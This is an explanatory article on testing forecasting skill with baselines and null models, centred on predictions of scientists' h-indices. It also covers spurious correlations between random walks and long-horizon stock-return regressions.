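# Null models and shuffled baselines as tests of forecasting skill

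## Forecasts, baselines and null models

Null models and shuffled baselines test whether a forecasting method has skill. A forecast can be accurate for uninteresting reasons. Someone who predicts that a city of two million people will have about two million next year will be nearly right without showing any understanding of why cities grow. Statisticians, economists and meteorologists have two main ways of separating this kind of accuracy from skill. They compare the method with a very simple rule, or they run it on artificial data from which they have removed whatever a good forecaster could have used.

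In 2012 the machine-learning researcher Daniel Acuna and two colleagues published a formula that forecasts a scientist's h-index, a measure of publications and citations, from five facts on a CV. Penner, Pan and colleagues (2013), in *On the Predictability of Future Impact in Science*, applied the formula to prominent scientists. It seemed to work, as its forecasts fifteen years ahead accounted for about three quarters of the variation among physicists and among biologists. They then built careers for imaginary physicists by adding up yearly rises in the h-index, each drawn at random from all the yearly rises in their data. An imaginary physicist with a high h-index has only had lucky draws, and will on average rise no faster from then on than others of the same age. Yet a formula that used only the current h-index scored far higher on these careers than the five-input formula had scored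 on the real ones. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, treats this as a standard example of the limits on predicting academic careers.

### The basic terms

The physicist Hirsch proposed the h-index in 2005 in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output*. The index is the largest number h such that a scientist has h papers with at least h citations each. A researcher whose five papers have 10, 6, 4, 3 and 1 citations has an h-index of 3, and one more citation to the fourth paper would raise it to 4. Hirsch pointed out that the index cannot decrease with time.

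That makes it a *running total*, a quantity that never falls, like a car's odometer reading. Its value at a given date is its *level*, and the change over an interval is its *increment*. In Nature's *Divinations of academic success may be flawed* (2013), Raj Kumar Pan, one of the researchers who invented the random careers, illustrated the difference with a person's height. Someone who grows from 150 to 152 centimetres has a new level very close to the old one, so anyone who compares the two will find a correlation, even if they would have guessed the two-centimetre increment badly.

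The *horizon*, written Δt, is the time between the forecaster's latest data and the date being forecast. A forecast made in 2020 about 2025, for example, has a horizon of five years. *Autocorrelation* is the correlation of a series with its own earlier values. Daily temperatures are autocorrelated, for instance, because warm days tend to follow warm days. A series can have strongly autocorrelated levels even if its increments have almost no autocorrelation. Penner and colleagues found that, in the stock market indices of five countries, an index's level still correlated strongly with its level 100 days earlier, but the autocorrelation of its returns, which are in effect its increments, died away quickly.

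A *random walk* is a series whose increments are independent random draws. The winnings of a gambler who wins a dollar on heads and loses one on tails follow a random walk. If the gambler instead loses nothing on tails, the winnings are a running total of heads, and the walk has *drift*, meaning that its average increment is not zero. The imaginary physicists' h-indices are random walks with drift.

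For a random walk without drift, the best forecast at any horizon is the last observed value. Nau, in *Notes on the random walk model*, cautions that this does not mean the forecaster believes nothing will change, only that they think a rise and a fall are equally likely. With drift, the best forecast adds the average increment for each step ahead. For example, a player who has won 6 dollars in a game with an average gain of 50 cents per toss should expect to have 11 dollars after ten more tosses.

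*R²* is the share of the variance in outcomes that a model's predictions account for. If the outcomes have a variance of 100 and the model's squared errors average 25, R² is 0.75.

### Changing the forecaster or changing the data

A *baseline* is a simple forecasting rule that a model must beat on the same real data. The simplest in common use is the *persistence forecast*, which carries the last observed value forward. A *null model* is a process that generates data lacking some chosen kind of information. Researchers run the same forecasting model on those data to see how well it appears to do.

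Comparing a model with a baseline measures how much the model adds. A high score on null data doesn't measure this directly, but it shows that the metric can be high even when there is nothing to predict, so a high score on real data is weak evidence of skill. How weak depends on what the researcher removed from the data and what remained. In the random-increment careers, all scientists have the same prospects. Penner and colleagues also built a paper-shuffle null, in which they randomly reassigned papers from the same career year among scientists but kept each scientist's real number of papers for each year. Differences in productivity therefore survived the shuffle, and a good score on those careers could partly reflect them.

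### Measuring the gain over a baseline

The usual measure of a model's gain over a baseline is the *skill score*:

skill score = 1 − (model's error ÷ baseline's error)

A perfect model scores 1, a model that matches the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0, with no lower limit. The American Meteorological Society gives a more general version for accuracy measures on which a perfect forecast does not score zero. This version divides the model's gain over the baseline by the gain a perfect forecast would bring.

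The ten daily temperature forecasts in JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by weather forecasting specialists, are a convenient example. A persistence forecast repeats the previous day's observed temperature, so the comparison starts on day 2.

| Day | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed (°C) | 8 | 12 | 13 | 18 | 10 | 16 | 19 | 23 | 24 |
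| Forecast | 10 | 9 | 15 | 22 | 13 | 17 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| Persistence | −1 | 8 | 12 | 13 | 18 | 10 | 16 | 19 | 23 |

The squared errors add up to 64 for the forecasts and 249 for persistence, so the skill score is 1 − 64/249, or 0.74. The forecasts' total squared error was about three quarters lower than it would have been if each day's forecast were the previous day's temperature. Nine days are too few for a reliable score, however. A nine-degree jump on day 2 accounts for 81 of persistence's 249, and without that day the score drops to 0.64. JWGFVR warns that skill scores can be unstable in small samples.

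R² is also a skill score. Its baseline forecasts the average outcome for every case, which is easy to beat when the outcome is a running total. Suppose five scientists have h-indices of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and five years later have 14, 22, 36, 43 and 55. Forecasting the average, 34, for all of them gives a total squared error of 1,070. Adding 4 (the average increment) to each scientist's present value gives a total squared error of 10, for an R² of 0.99. But this rule predicts the same increment for everyone, so it cannot help a committee identify which of the five will improve most. Its R² on the increments, which ranged from 2 to 6, is zero.

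### Three meanings of "skill"

People who claim that a model has skill may mean that it beats chance, a forecast based only on the present value, or the rule now in use. These claims are easy to confuse, and a model can satisfy one but not another.

Chance is usually the weakest baseline. JWGFVR gives a made-up year of daily rain forecasts in which 304 out of 365 were right. Random forecasts with the same number of rainy and dry calls would have been right on about 209 days, which gives the forecasts a skill score of 0.61. But it rained on only 105 days, so a rule of never forecasting rain would have been wrong 105 times, against the forecaster's 61. Measured against that rule, the skill is 0.42. JWGFVR advises that random chance is usually not the best comparison in meteorology, and recommends persistence or the long-term average. For running totals, the test against chance is nearly worthless.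 When Penner and colleagues fitted their regressions to the synthetic careers, the standard significance test gave a p-value below one in a million. The relation between present and future h-index in those careers was not due to chance, but it had nothing to do with anyone's promise as a scientist.

The comparison with the present value is harder to pass. *Persistence*, which forecasts no change from the present value, is the natural baseline for a series without a trend. For a running total, a fair baseline also allows for growth, such as the average increment or the person's own recent rate. *Predictive analysis of multiple future scientific impacts by embedding a heterogeneous network*, for example, describes a model for predicting which scientists will have an h-index in the top 0.1 percent. At the model's best threshold, its F value, which combines the share of its picks that were right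 with the share of top scientists it picked, was 0.748. Simply naming the scientists already in the top 0.1 percent in 2013 also gave 0.748. The model did better on AUC (the probability that a method ranks a true member of the top group above a non-member), with 0.969 against 0.852. Part of that lead probably comes from the form of the baseline, which only separates scientists into two groups and cannot rank them within either. Ranking everyone by present h-index would have been a harder baseline to beat and used no more information.

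Acuna defended the 2012 formula by telling Nature that his team was comparing its forecasts with "the status quo", by which he meant the present h-index alone. Northwestern University's *Predicting the Future Success of Scientists* (2012) makes the same comparison and reports that the formula is more than twice as accurate. This comparison is useful, since an employer can gain from replacing a bad rule with a better one even if the better one is unremarkable. But a still simpler rule might do as well, and Nature reported that the psychologist Miguel García-Pérez had found one, which assumes that researchers will go on publishing and collecting citations as they have in the past few years. It is also doubtful that hiring committees ever relied on the h-index alone. By Northwestern's own account, they used their instincts and research, with the h-index as an increasingly common supplement,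 and nobody tested the formula against a committee.

### Trivial predictability and spurious relations

A high score can hide two different faults. One is *trivial predictability*, where the accuracy is real but requires only knowing the present value. A scientist with an h-index of 50 will certainly have an h-index of at least 50 in five years, so a forecast of at least 50 will be correct. Seasons produce the same effect in weather data. ECMWF (2015), the European weather-forecasting centre, tells its users that correlating forecasts directly with observations can give misleadingly high values because of seasonal variation. It says the established practice is to subtract the climate average from both before comparing them.

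Whether such accuracy is useful depends on the decision. Hirsch (2007), in *Does the h-index have predictive power?*, distinguished ranking candidates by their expected cumulative achievement after twenty years from ranking them by what they will produce from now on, which is what matters to someone awarding a research grant. A candidate's present level helps with the cumulative ranking but may be nearly irrelevant to the grant decision.

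A *spurious relation* is an apparent link between unrelated series, produced by their autocorrelation. If you toss two coins a thousand times each and keep a running count of heads for each, the two counts will correlate almost perfectly, although neither coin affects the other. Ordinary correlation assumes a stable mean and variance. Duke University's *Data concepts* explains that if a series keeps growing, its mean and variance are not well defined, and so neither are its correlations with other variables.

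To test for trivial predictability, the researcher needs a baseline that already includes the present value. Shuffling away the link between each scientist's present and future would not help, because the link is genuine and destroying it would make the model look good by comparison. To test for a spurious relation, the researcher needs null data in which the two series are unconnected but each keeps its own autocorrelation. Alternatively, the researcher can correlate the increments and see whether the link survives, which it does not in the coin example. *The case for caution in predicting scientists' future impact*, a separate comment by Penner, Pan and colleagues (2013), cites the economists Granger and Newbold's 1974 paper on spurious regressions as a source for its warning about cumulative variables. The statistics are similar, but the h-index case seems better described as trivial predictability,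 since a scientist's future h-index includes the present one.

### Fitting the past and forecasting the future

The scores above also depend on the data used to compute them. A curve with ten adjustable coefficients can pass exactly through ten past observations, giving an R² of 1, and still miss the eleventh by any distance. The textbook chapter *Evaluating forecast accuracy* therefore treats errors on the fitted data as an unreliable guide and sets aside test data that are not used to fit the model. In a time series, the test data should come after the training data. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) describes two ways to do this. The forecaster can fix one forecast origin and predict everything after it, or roll the origin forward, adding each new observation to the training data. Rolling the origin gives more test cases, but careless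 use lets information from the future leak into the model.

A rolling persistence forecast also looks deceptively good on a chart. It copies the real series one step late, so it follows every rise and fall. Hewamalage and colleagues observe that viewers notice the small horizontal gap between the lines, although the error is the vertical gap. They add that any model that beats persistence on a driftless random walk has done so by luck, which a large enough test set should reveal.

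Testing on later data does not remove trivial predictability, though. A line fitted to half of the random-increment careers forecasts the other half about as well as it fits the first, because in both halves most of the future total has already accumulated when the forecast is made.

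## Why running totals look predictable

A future running total includes today's total, so anyone who knows today's total already knows part of the future one. For the simplest kind of running total, a sum of independent random increments, a few lines of algebra give the size of that part.

### Scientists with identical prospects

Penner and colleagues worked through this case to explain why h-index forecasts score so well. Suppose a scientist's h-index rises each year by a random amount with mean μ and variance σ², independently of other years. The h-index at career age t, h(t), is then the sum of t independent draws.

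Means add, so the mean of h(t) is tμ. The variances of independent quantities also add, so the variance of h(t) is tσ². The members of a cohort therefore spread further apart every year, even though they differ only in luck.

The covariance of the present and future totals measures how far they vary together. The future total, h(t+Δt), is h(t) plus Δt further rises. Those rises are independent of everything before them, so they add nothing to the covariance. What remains is the covariance of h(t) with itself, which is its variance, tσ². To get the correlation, divide the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations:

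correlation = tσ² ÷ √(tσ² × (t + Δt)σ²) = √(t ÷ (t + Δt))

With a single predictor, R² is the square of the correlation:

R² = t ÷ (t + Δt)

R² is the share of the yearly rises in the future total that have already happened, so it does not depend on μ or σ². For a forecast made at career age 10 with a horizon of 5 years, 10 of the 15 rises are in the past, and R² is 0.67. At age 3 with a horizon of 15 years, 3 of the 18 are in the past, and R² is 0.17.

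In this model, young and old scientists are equally hard to forecast. The best forecast is the present h-index plus μΔt, and its squared error averages σ²Δt at every age. With σ² = 1 and a horizon of 15 years, a typical error is about 4 points. R² is still higher for older cohorts because their members' h-indices already differ more, so the same errors are a smaller share of the variance. Penner and colleagues found that h-index regressions did worse on young scientists and attributed part of the gap to this effect.

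### Mixing career ages

The 2012 formula came from a regression that pooled scientists of all career ages. Pooling raises R² further because older scientists have had more years to build up their totals.

Suppose a dataset contains scientists of many ages, all with the same μ and σ². Their present h-indices now differ both through luck and through age, and the variance of the present totals, V, has a part for each:

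V = σ²E[t] + μ²Var(t)

Here E[t] is the average career age in the data and Var(t) is the variance of the ages. The future total is still the present total plus independent rises with a variance of σ²Δt, whatever the person's age. The covariance of the present and future totals is therefore V, the variance of the future total is V + σ²Δt, and

R² = V ÷ (V + σ²Δt)

For example, suppose μ and σ² both equal 1, as they would if yearly rises followed a Poisson distribution with an average of one point a year, and ages run evenly from 1 to 20. The ages have a mean of 10.5 and a variance of 33.25, so V is 43.75. At a horizon of 15 years, R² is 43.75 ÷ 58.75, or 0.74.

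| Scientists in the data | R² at 5 years | R² at 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| All at career age 3 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| All at career age 10 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| All at career age 20 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Ages 1 to 20 together | 0.90 | 0.74 |

The pooled score is higher than any single cohort's score. It is also almost the same as the 0.75 and 0.76 that Penner and colleagues got for real physicists and biologists at the same horizon. The closeness is a coincidence, because 1 is a round number, not an estimate of μ or σ². Still, an R² of about 0.75 can arise when nobody's growth is predictable.

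Most of the 0.74 comes from age. A forecaster who knew only each scientist's career age, and predicted the average for that age, would score 33.25 ÷ 58.75, or 0.57. In this model, adding career age to the regression's predictors, as the 2012 formula did, does not correct for this. The best forecast is still the present h-index plus 15, the variance of its errors is still 15, and the variance of the outcomes is still 58.75.

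A baseline that allows for age does help. In this example, the variance of the future total around the average for the scientist's own age is 25.5, so the score drops from 0.74 to 1 − 15/25.5, or 0.41. The rest of the 0.74 came from comparing people at different career stages.

A researcher can therefore raise R² just by collecting a wider range of ages. If the same example covers ages 1 to 40, V becomes 153.75 and R² at 15 years rises to 0.91, although the errors are the same size as before.

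### When people really differ

Real careers do not fit the extreme assumption of identical prospects. Penner and colleagues also ran the regression separately for each career age. For prominent biologists, ten-year forecasts had an R² of 0.63 from the third year of a career and 0.73 from the fifth, whereas the formula t ÷ (t + Δt) gives 0.23 and 0.33.

We can model real differences by giving each person their own average yearly rise, which varies between people with variance τ². Someone who gains a quarter of a point a year more than others will be 2.5 points ahead after ten years. These differences grow in proportion to t, so their variance grows in proportion to t², and the variance of h(t) becomes t²τ² + tσ².

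Take σ² = 1, τ² = 0.1, a career age of 10 and a horizon of 5 years:

- The variance of the present total is 100 × 0.1 + 10 = 20.
- The variance of the future total is 225 × 0.1 + 15 = 37.5.
- Their covariance is 10 × 15 × 0.1 + 10 = 25.

R² for the future total is 25² ÷ (20 × 37.5), or 0.83. The five-year increase has a variance of 25 × 0.1 + 5 = 7.5 and a covariance with the present total of 10 × 5 × 0.1 = 5, so its R² is 5² ÷ (20 × 7.5), or 0.17.

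With identical people, the score for the total would have been 0.67 and the score for the increase would have been 0. Real differences in growth raised the score for the total to 0.83, but someone who saw only that number could not tell how much of it reflected those differences. The same differences moved the score for the increase away from zero.

The 0.17 is less poor than it looks. In general, R² for the increase is the product of two fractions:

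R² (increase) = [tτ² ÷ (tτ² + σ²)] × [Δtτ² ÷ (Δtτ² + σ²)]

Here, real differences between people account for half of the variance in present totals and one third of the variance in the coming five-year increases. Even someone who knew every person's true average rise could explain no more than that third, because the rest of the variance in increases comes from luck that has not happened yet. The forecast from the present total explains half of that third, or one sixth of the variance in increases.

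For the biologists, a τ² of about 0.36σ² would give an R² for the total of 0.63 from the third year and 0.76 from the fifth, close to what Penner and colleagues found. The fit is only rough, since their regressions used three inputs besides the h-index. A tendency for good years to follow good years would also produce much the same scores as lasting differences between people. Still, luck and accumulation alone do not seem to explain scores this high in single cohorts.

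### The same errors, divided by different variances

A model fitted by ordinary least squares, with the present total among its predictors, makes exactly the same errors whether it forecasts totals or increases. The gap between 0.83 and 0.17 therefore does not mean that it forecasts totals better.

Suppose the regression forecasts the future total as

a + b × (present total) + c × (other predictor)

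Subtracting the present total from both this forecast and the outcome leaves every error unchanged. The outcome becomes the increase, and the forecast becomes a + (b − 1) × (present total) + c × (other predictor). So each set of coefficients for predicting the future total has a matching set for predicting the increase, with the same errors. Least squares minimizes the sum of squared errors, so it picks matching sets in the two problems. The fitted coefficients on the present total therefore differ by exactly 1, and the residuals are identical.

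In the example above, the variance of the residuals is 6.25 either way. Divided by 37.5, the variance of the totals, it leaves an R² of 0.83. Divided by 7.5, the variance of the increases, it leaves 0.17. In general:

1 − R² (increase) = [1 − R² (total)] × variance of totals ÷ variance of increases

The formula gives the score above which a forecast of the total shows skill. The rule "present total plus the average increase" has an R² of zero for the increase. In the example, its R² for the total is 1 − 7.5/37.5, or 0.80, so the model's 0.83 should be compared with 0.80, not zero. The model's skill score over the rule is 1 − 6.25/7.5, or 0.17, which is its R² for the increase. The five scientists described earlier are the limiting case, with an R² of 0.99 for the total and zero for the increase.

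Switching from running totals to increments replaces an easy baseline with a harder one. The easy baseline lacked the present total, which the user of the forecast already had. The switch does not remove information from the model or make it forecast worse.

The identity holds only if both regressions use the same people and the same predictors, and neither penalises large coefficients. Penner and colleagues used elastic-net regression, which pulls coefficients towards zero. A coefficient of zero on the present total means ignoring it when the outcome is the future total, but carrying it forward in full when the outcome is the increase, so the two penalised fits can differ somewhat. The identity also fails if the researcher forecasts the logarithm of the total, because the present total then no longer subtracts out.

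### Unrelated series that appear related

Spurious relations like the one between the two counts of heads described earlier also turn up in real records. Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, compared the Church of England's share of English marriages with the death rate for each year from 1866 to 1911. The correlation was 0.95. By the usual test, the odds against getting a correlation that high by chance were many millions to one. Yule thought the relation was meaningless and the test was at fault. The test assumes that each year's figures are independent of the other years', but both series mostly drifted downwards for decades.

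Yule drew playing cards at random from a double pack, counting black cards as positive and red ones as negative, and kept a running sum. If the first of ten values in such a sum lies 1 unit above the average of the ten, the last will on average lie about 0.58 below it. The whole sample therefore tends to slope up or down, and two sloping samples correlate strongly, positively if they slope the same way and negatively if they do not. In the cleanest version of the experiment, Yule drew numbered counters from a bag and calculated 600 correlations between independent running sums, each ten draws long. The correlations averaged close to zero, but their standard deviation was 0.51, compared with 0.32 for the unsummed draws.

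In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) generated pairs of independent random walks, each 50 steps long, and regressed one on the other. Although the walks were unrelated, the result was significant at the 5 percent level in about three quarters of 100 runs. They calculated that a t-statistic would have to exceed about 11, rather than the usual 2, to count as significant. With five unrelated random walks as predictors, the test falsely indicated a relation 96 percent of the time, and the average R², corrected for the number of predictors, was 0.59.

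A longer record does not solve the problem. Phillips proved in 1986 that the test statistics in regressions between independent random walks grow without limit as the series lengthen, so the false relation looks ever more significant. Ernst, Shepp and Wyner recount this proof in *Yule's "Nonsense Correlation" Solved!* and calculate that the correlation between two long independent random walks has a standard deviation of nearly 0.5. In their simulation with 10,000 steps, the middle 95 percent of correlations ran from −0.83 to 0.83.

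Other measures of association have much the same problem. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, show that the standard deviations of the usual rank correlations, Spearman's and Kendall's, settle at 0.47 and 0.33 as the walks get longer. With 2,000 observations, the ordinary test treats any Spearman correlation beyond 0.044 as significant, so it almost always gives a false positive. Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, examined distance correlation, which also detects curved relations and has a true value of zero only for independent variables. For independent random walks it averaged 0.51 with 50 steps and 0.50 with 5,000, while for the increments of the same walks it fell from 0.24 to 0.025. Granger, Hyung and Jeon, in *Spurious regressions with stationary series*, found similar results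 for series that are positively autocorrelated but do not wander indefinitely. The same problem arises with brain recordings, whose signals can drift slowly.

This resembles the h-index case, but the correlations have different causes. A scientist's present and future h-indices are correlated because they share their first t increments. As the number of scientists grows, the correlation settles at √(t ÷ (t + Δt)). It is correctly judged significant, and a forecast of the future level from the present one will also work for new scientists. Two independent random walks share no increments, so their correlation averages zero over many pairs. It is high in a particular pair only because each walk happened to trend up or down. A significance test will wrongly indicate a relationship, and a forecast of one walk from the other will fail once they stop moving together.

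Granger and Newbold recommended taking the changes in any highly autocorrelated variable, and suggested fitting the model to both levels and changes. In their simulations with random walks, the test on changes wrongly found a relation in 2 to 10 percent of runs, depending on the number of predictors, which is roughly the rate expected of a 5 percent test. They did not claim that taking changes would solve every problem. They also described a low Durbin–Watson statistic in the regression on levels as a warning sign. The statistic is near 2 when successive errors are unrelated and near 0 when each error closely resembles the one before. It averaged 0.32 when they regressed one random walk on another.

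Their most striking real example is the economist Sheppard's regression of United Kingdom consumption from 1947 to 1962 on the money stock and autonomous expenditure. The corrected R² was 0.99 for the levels and −0.03 for the changes. Sheppard took changes in the predictors as well as in the outcome, so the two regressions used different information and made different errors, and the identity above does not apply.

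### Stock returns over long horizons

Scores based on increments can still be inflated, because increments over long horizons overlap, and overlapping increments are correlated even if the yearly rises are independent. Penner and colleagues state that, in their random model, the increases over two windows have zero covariance if one starts later than the other. This holds only if the windows do not overlap. Two five-year windows that start a year apart share four years, so their covariance is 4σ², where σ² is the variance of one year's rise.

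Financial economists ran into a version of this problem with stock returns. They often regress the return over the next several years on something known today, such as the dividend yield (the dividend divided by the share price). A standard textbook reported that R² never exceeded 2 percent for returns over one month but reached 14 percent over two years and 26 percent over four. Many took this as evidence that returns are predictable in the long run, even if nearly unpredictable from month to month.

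Boudoukh, Richardson and Whitelaw (2005), in *The Myth of Long-Horizon Predictability*, argued that R² would rise with the horizon in the same way even if returns were not predictable at all. In any limited record, the dividend yield will correlate slightly with the next year's return by chance. If one year had an unusually high return, that year falls inside five overlapping five-year returns. The yields at the start of those five windows were nearly the same, because the dividend yield has a yearly autocorrelation of about 0.95. One coincidence therefore enters the five-year regression about five times.

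Over a horizon of Δt years, the slope of the regression is nearly Δt times the one-year slope, so the variance it seems to explain is nearly Δt² times as large. The variance of the returns is only Δt times as large, so R² is nearly Δt times its one-year value. It falls a little short because the autocorrelation is below 1. At two years, the slope is 1.953 times the one-year slope, so R² is 1.953² ÷ 2 ≈ 1.91 times its one-year value.

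The table gives R² as a multiple of its one-year value. Boudoukh and colleagues simulated 75-year records with no predictability and left out those whose one-year R² was too close to zero to divide by.

| Horizon | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, no predictability | 1.91 | 2.73 | 3.47 | 4.14 |
| Simulations, no predictability | 1.96 | 2.88 | 3.77 | 4.61 |
| Actual returns and dividend yields, 1926–2004 | 1.85 | 3.07 | 3.51 | 4.02 |

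The actual R² rose from about 5 percent at one year to 21 percent at five, much as it would have with no predictability. Boudoukh and colleagues also calculated that, when there is nothing to predict, the estimated slopes at one and two years have a correlation of 99 percent, and those at one and five years 94 percent. In the simulated 75-year records, the correlations were lower, at 97 and 84 percent. Running the regression at five horizons therefore gives little more evidence than running it at one.

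Boudoukh and colleagues acknowledge that the standard model of predictable returns leads to a similar pattern, so this pattern does not prove that returns are unpredictable. They instead tested all five horizons jointly, allowing for the correlations between the estimates. None of the usual predictors, including the dividend yield, was significant at the 10 percent level when they judged it against simulated data. Two newer predictors were significant: a payout yield that counts share repurchases and new share issues, and the proportion of new financing that companies raise by issuing shares.

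In the long-horizon result for stock returns, R² rises with the horizon. For a running total it falls, because a smaller share of the future total has already accumulated. If returns are truly unpredictable, the regression's apparent accuracy will not carry over to new data, where its forecasts will do no better than the average return. Today's h-index, by contrast, will still be a good guide to the h-index in five years. Taking increments cannot help with the stock returns, since a return is already an increment.

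More data would shrink the chance correlation between the dividend yield and the next year's return, which it would not do for two random walks. But even seventy-five years of returns contain only fifteen separate five-year periods. Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson found in *Long-Horizon Predictability* (2019) that using overlapping returns brings only a marginal benefit, and showed in *Biases in long-horizon predictive regressions* (2022) that the bias in long-horizon estimates grows as the horizon becomes a larger fraction of the record.

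## Forecasting the h-index, and the synthetic careers that matched it

Boudoukh and colleagues checked the stock-return results by simulating records with nothing to predict. Penner and colleagues did the same for forecasts of the h-index. The implications of their simulations depend on how the forecasts worked and what the forecasters concluded from them.

### The 2012 formula

Acuna, Allesina and Kording took their scientists from Academic Tree, a website that lists researchers' mentors, students and collaborators. Singer (2012), in *Crystal ball*, reports that they started with more than 38,000 biologists, 34,800 of them neuroscientists, and looked up their citations in Scopus. They kept people who had published their first paper 5 to 12 years earlier and had an h-index of at least 4, which left about 3,000 neuroscientists. The note on their online calculator gives the minimum h-index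 as 5. Northwestern University reports that they also had data on 57 fruit fly researchers and 151 evolutionary scientists.

They fitted a linear regression with five inputs. One equation forecasts the h-index a year ahead, and others cover longer horizons. The one-year equation is

h next year = 0.76 + 0.37√n + 0.97h − 0.07y + 0.02j + 0.03q

Here n is the number of papers, h the present h-index, y the years since the first paper and j the number of different journals. The last input, q, is the number of papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Nature Neuroscience*, *Neuron* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

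A hypothetical neuroscientist published a first paper eight years ago and now has an h-index of 12. Their 30 papers appeared in 12 journals, and two of the papers were in the five leading journals.

| Term | Value | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | – | 0.76 |
| Papers (n) | 30 | 2.03 |
| Present h-index (h) | 12 | 11.64 |
| Years since first paper (y) | 8 | −0.56 |
| Journals (j) | 12 | 0.24 |
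| Papers in leading journals (q) | 2 | 0.06 |
| **Forecast** | | **14.17** |

The present h-index, carried forward almost in full, makes up more than four fifths of the forecast. The other terms mostly estimate how fast this person's h-index is rising. Someone with the same record after four years instead of eight would get a forecast 0.28 points higher, which makes sense because that person has progressed faster.

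In *Can scientists’ success be reduced to a formula, asks Philip Ball*, Ball took the equation to mean that the h-index will probably rise by a fixed amount of about 0.76, with small adjustments. This reading seems to come from a misprint in Ball's version of the equation, which has n to the power −1/2 instead of the square root of n. Penner and colleagues, who refitted the model, use the square root. In the example, the misprint would cut the papers' contribution from 2.03 points to 0.07 and the forecast rise from 2.2 points to 0.2.

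*Predicting h-index*, a blog post about the formula, gives its R² as 0.92 at one year, 0.67 at five and 0.48 at ten. According to Singer, the present h-index alone had an R² of about 0.5 at five years. Adding the other four inputs therefore removed about a third of the remaining squared error (1 − 0.33/0.5 = 0.34), which makes a typical error about a fifth smaller. This gain does not fit Northwestern's claim that the formula was more than twice as accurate as the h-index. The claim may refer to ten years, the horizon in Northwestern's announcement. If it does, and if accuracy means R², the present h-index alone must have had an R² below 0.24 at that horizon.

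The online calculator let scientists enter their own figures. *Predicting h-index* reports a test using its writer's data from two years earlier, when the writer's h-index was 12. The calculator forecast 19, and Google Scholar showed 17. The forecast was about 12 percent too high for the total and 40 percent too high for the rise, which was 5 points instead of 7. One person's result is weak evidence, and the formula's developers had warned that the formula would probably be less meaningful outside the life sciences. A reader reported in January 2025 that the link to the calculator was dead.

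Simply Statistics' *What's wrong with the predicting h-index paper* (2012) objected that the team had not reported how large the forecast errors were, and that the calculator showed no margin of uncertainty. It also asked whether the team had tested the formula on scientists other than those used to fit it. After the team replied, the blog's writer thought the statistics less flawed than they first seemed, but still doubted that the data could support a useful prediction. The error sizes matter because, with an R² of 0.67, the typical error is 57 percent of the standard deviation of the outcomes. If the neuroscientists' h-indices had a standard deviation of 8 points, a typical five-year forecast would be off by 4.6 points.

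In a passage that Singer quotes, the team also took comfort from the results, which they said showed that "the future is not so random". Northwestern's announcement goes further and presents the predictability of success as evidence that important discoveries come from hard work and not from luck. Both conclusions rely on inferring the cause of a high score from the score itself, and synthetic careers can test that inference.

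### Separating the cohorts

Penner and colleagues began with a simpler objection, that the formula mixed scientists of all career ages. In a comment in *Physics Today*, they fitted the model to 100 assistant professors of physics, two from each of the top 50 departments in the United States. With all career ages together, it forecast the h-index respectably up to six years ahead. R² was much lower when they analysed scientists one, two and three years after their first paper as separate cohorts. The model was similarly weak for the first three or four years of the careers of 200 highly cited physicists.

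They argued that this is a serious limitation because many hiring decisions concern people early in their careers. The warning is fair for anyone who might use the calculator on a doctoral student. It is less damaging to the published formula, because the calculator's note restricts it to people 5 to 12 years after their first paper, and the three cohorts fall outside that range. Some of the drop also occurs because R² is lower for young cohorts even when the forecasts are equally accurate.

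The larger study covered 762 careers in six groups.

| Group | Scientists | How Penner and colleagues chose them | Mean h-index | Mean career age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent physicists | 200 | 100 with the most citation credit in *Physical Review Letters*, and 100 others with 10 to 50 papers there | 56 | 40 |
| Prominent cell biologists | 100 | Top careers by publications in *Cell* | 97 | 40 |
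| Prominent mathematicians | 50 | Most papers in *Annals of Mathematics* | 20 | 63 |
| Assistant professors of physics | 100 | Two from each of 50 US departments | 15 | 11 |
| Graphene researchers | 176 | Public profiles with more than 10 papers, plus two Nobel laureates | 12 | 10 |
| Molecular biologists and neuroscientists | 136 | Public profiles with more than 10 papers | 17 | 17 |

The R² of about 0.75 at 15 years came from regressions that mixed prominent physicists and biologists of all ages. Separate regressions for the third, fifth and seventh career years gave lower values, though the biologists' remained fairly high.

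The coefficients also differed between groups of scientists. In the mixed data, the present h-index had the largest standardized coefficient, followed at long horizons by the number of papers, and the two journal inputs had little weight. Among biologists early in their careers, papers in leading journals had about as much weight as the h-index. Penner and colleagues also split the prominent physicists into the 100 most cited and 100 others who were prolific, and got different coefficients and somewhat different scores for the two groups. A committee that used one set of weights for everyone would therefore be using the wrong ones for many candidates.

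Penner and colleagues gave the model one advantage in these re-runs by estimating new coefficients for each group, while the calculator applied the neuroscientists' coefficients to every user, whatever their field. Nature reported that García-Pérez re-ran the model with data on careers in psychology and found that it forecast poorly.

Penner and colleagues treat the scores for prominent scientists as an upper limit on how predictable careers are, since their data leave out people who did little and then left science. They may be right, but choosing people for their eventual success can also lower R². It removes those who would have ended with a low h-index, so outcomes vary less and errors of the same size make up a larger share of the variance.

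### Careers made from random rises

Separating the cohorts removes the inflation that comes from mixing ages, but not the part that comes from accumulation. To show how large the combined effect can be, Penner and colleagues built careers in which nothing else could produce a high score. Their procedure for the random-increment null was:

1. List the rise in every physicist's h-index from each year to the next, and put all the rises in one pool.
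2. Take one real physicist and note the length of the career.
3. Draw one rise at random from the pool for each year of that career, and add them up as they come. The sum after each year is an imaginary physicist's h-index.
4. Do the same for the other careers. Then regress the imaginary physicists' future h-index on their present one and record R².

Suppose the pool consists of the rises 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 3. An imaginary physicist who draws 1, 0, 3 and 0 over four years has an h-index of 1, 1, 4 and 4 in those years. The expected rise in the fifth year is 0.75, the average of the pool, and it would also be 0.75 after four zeros.

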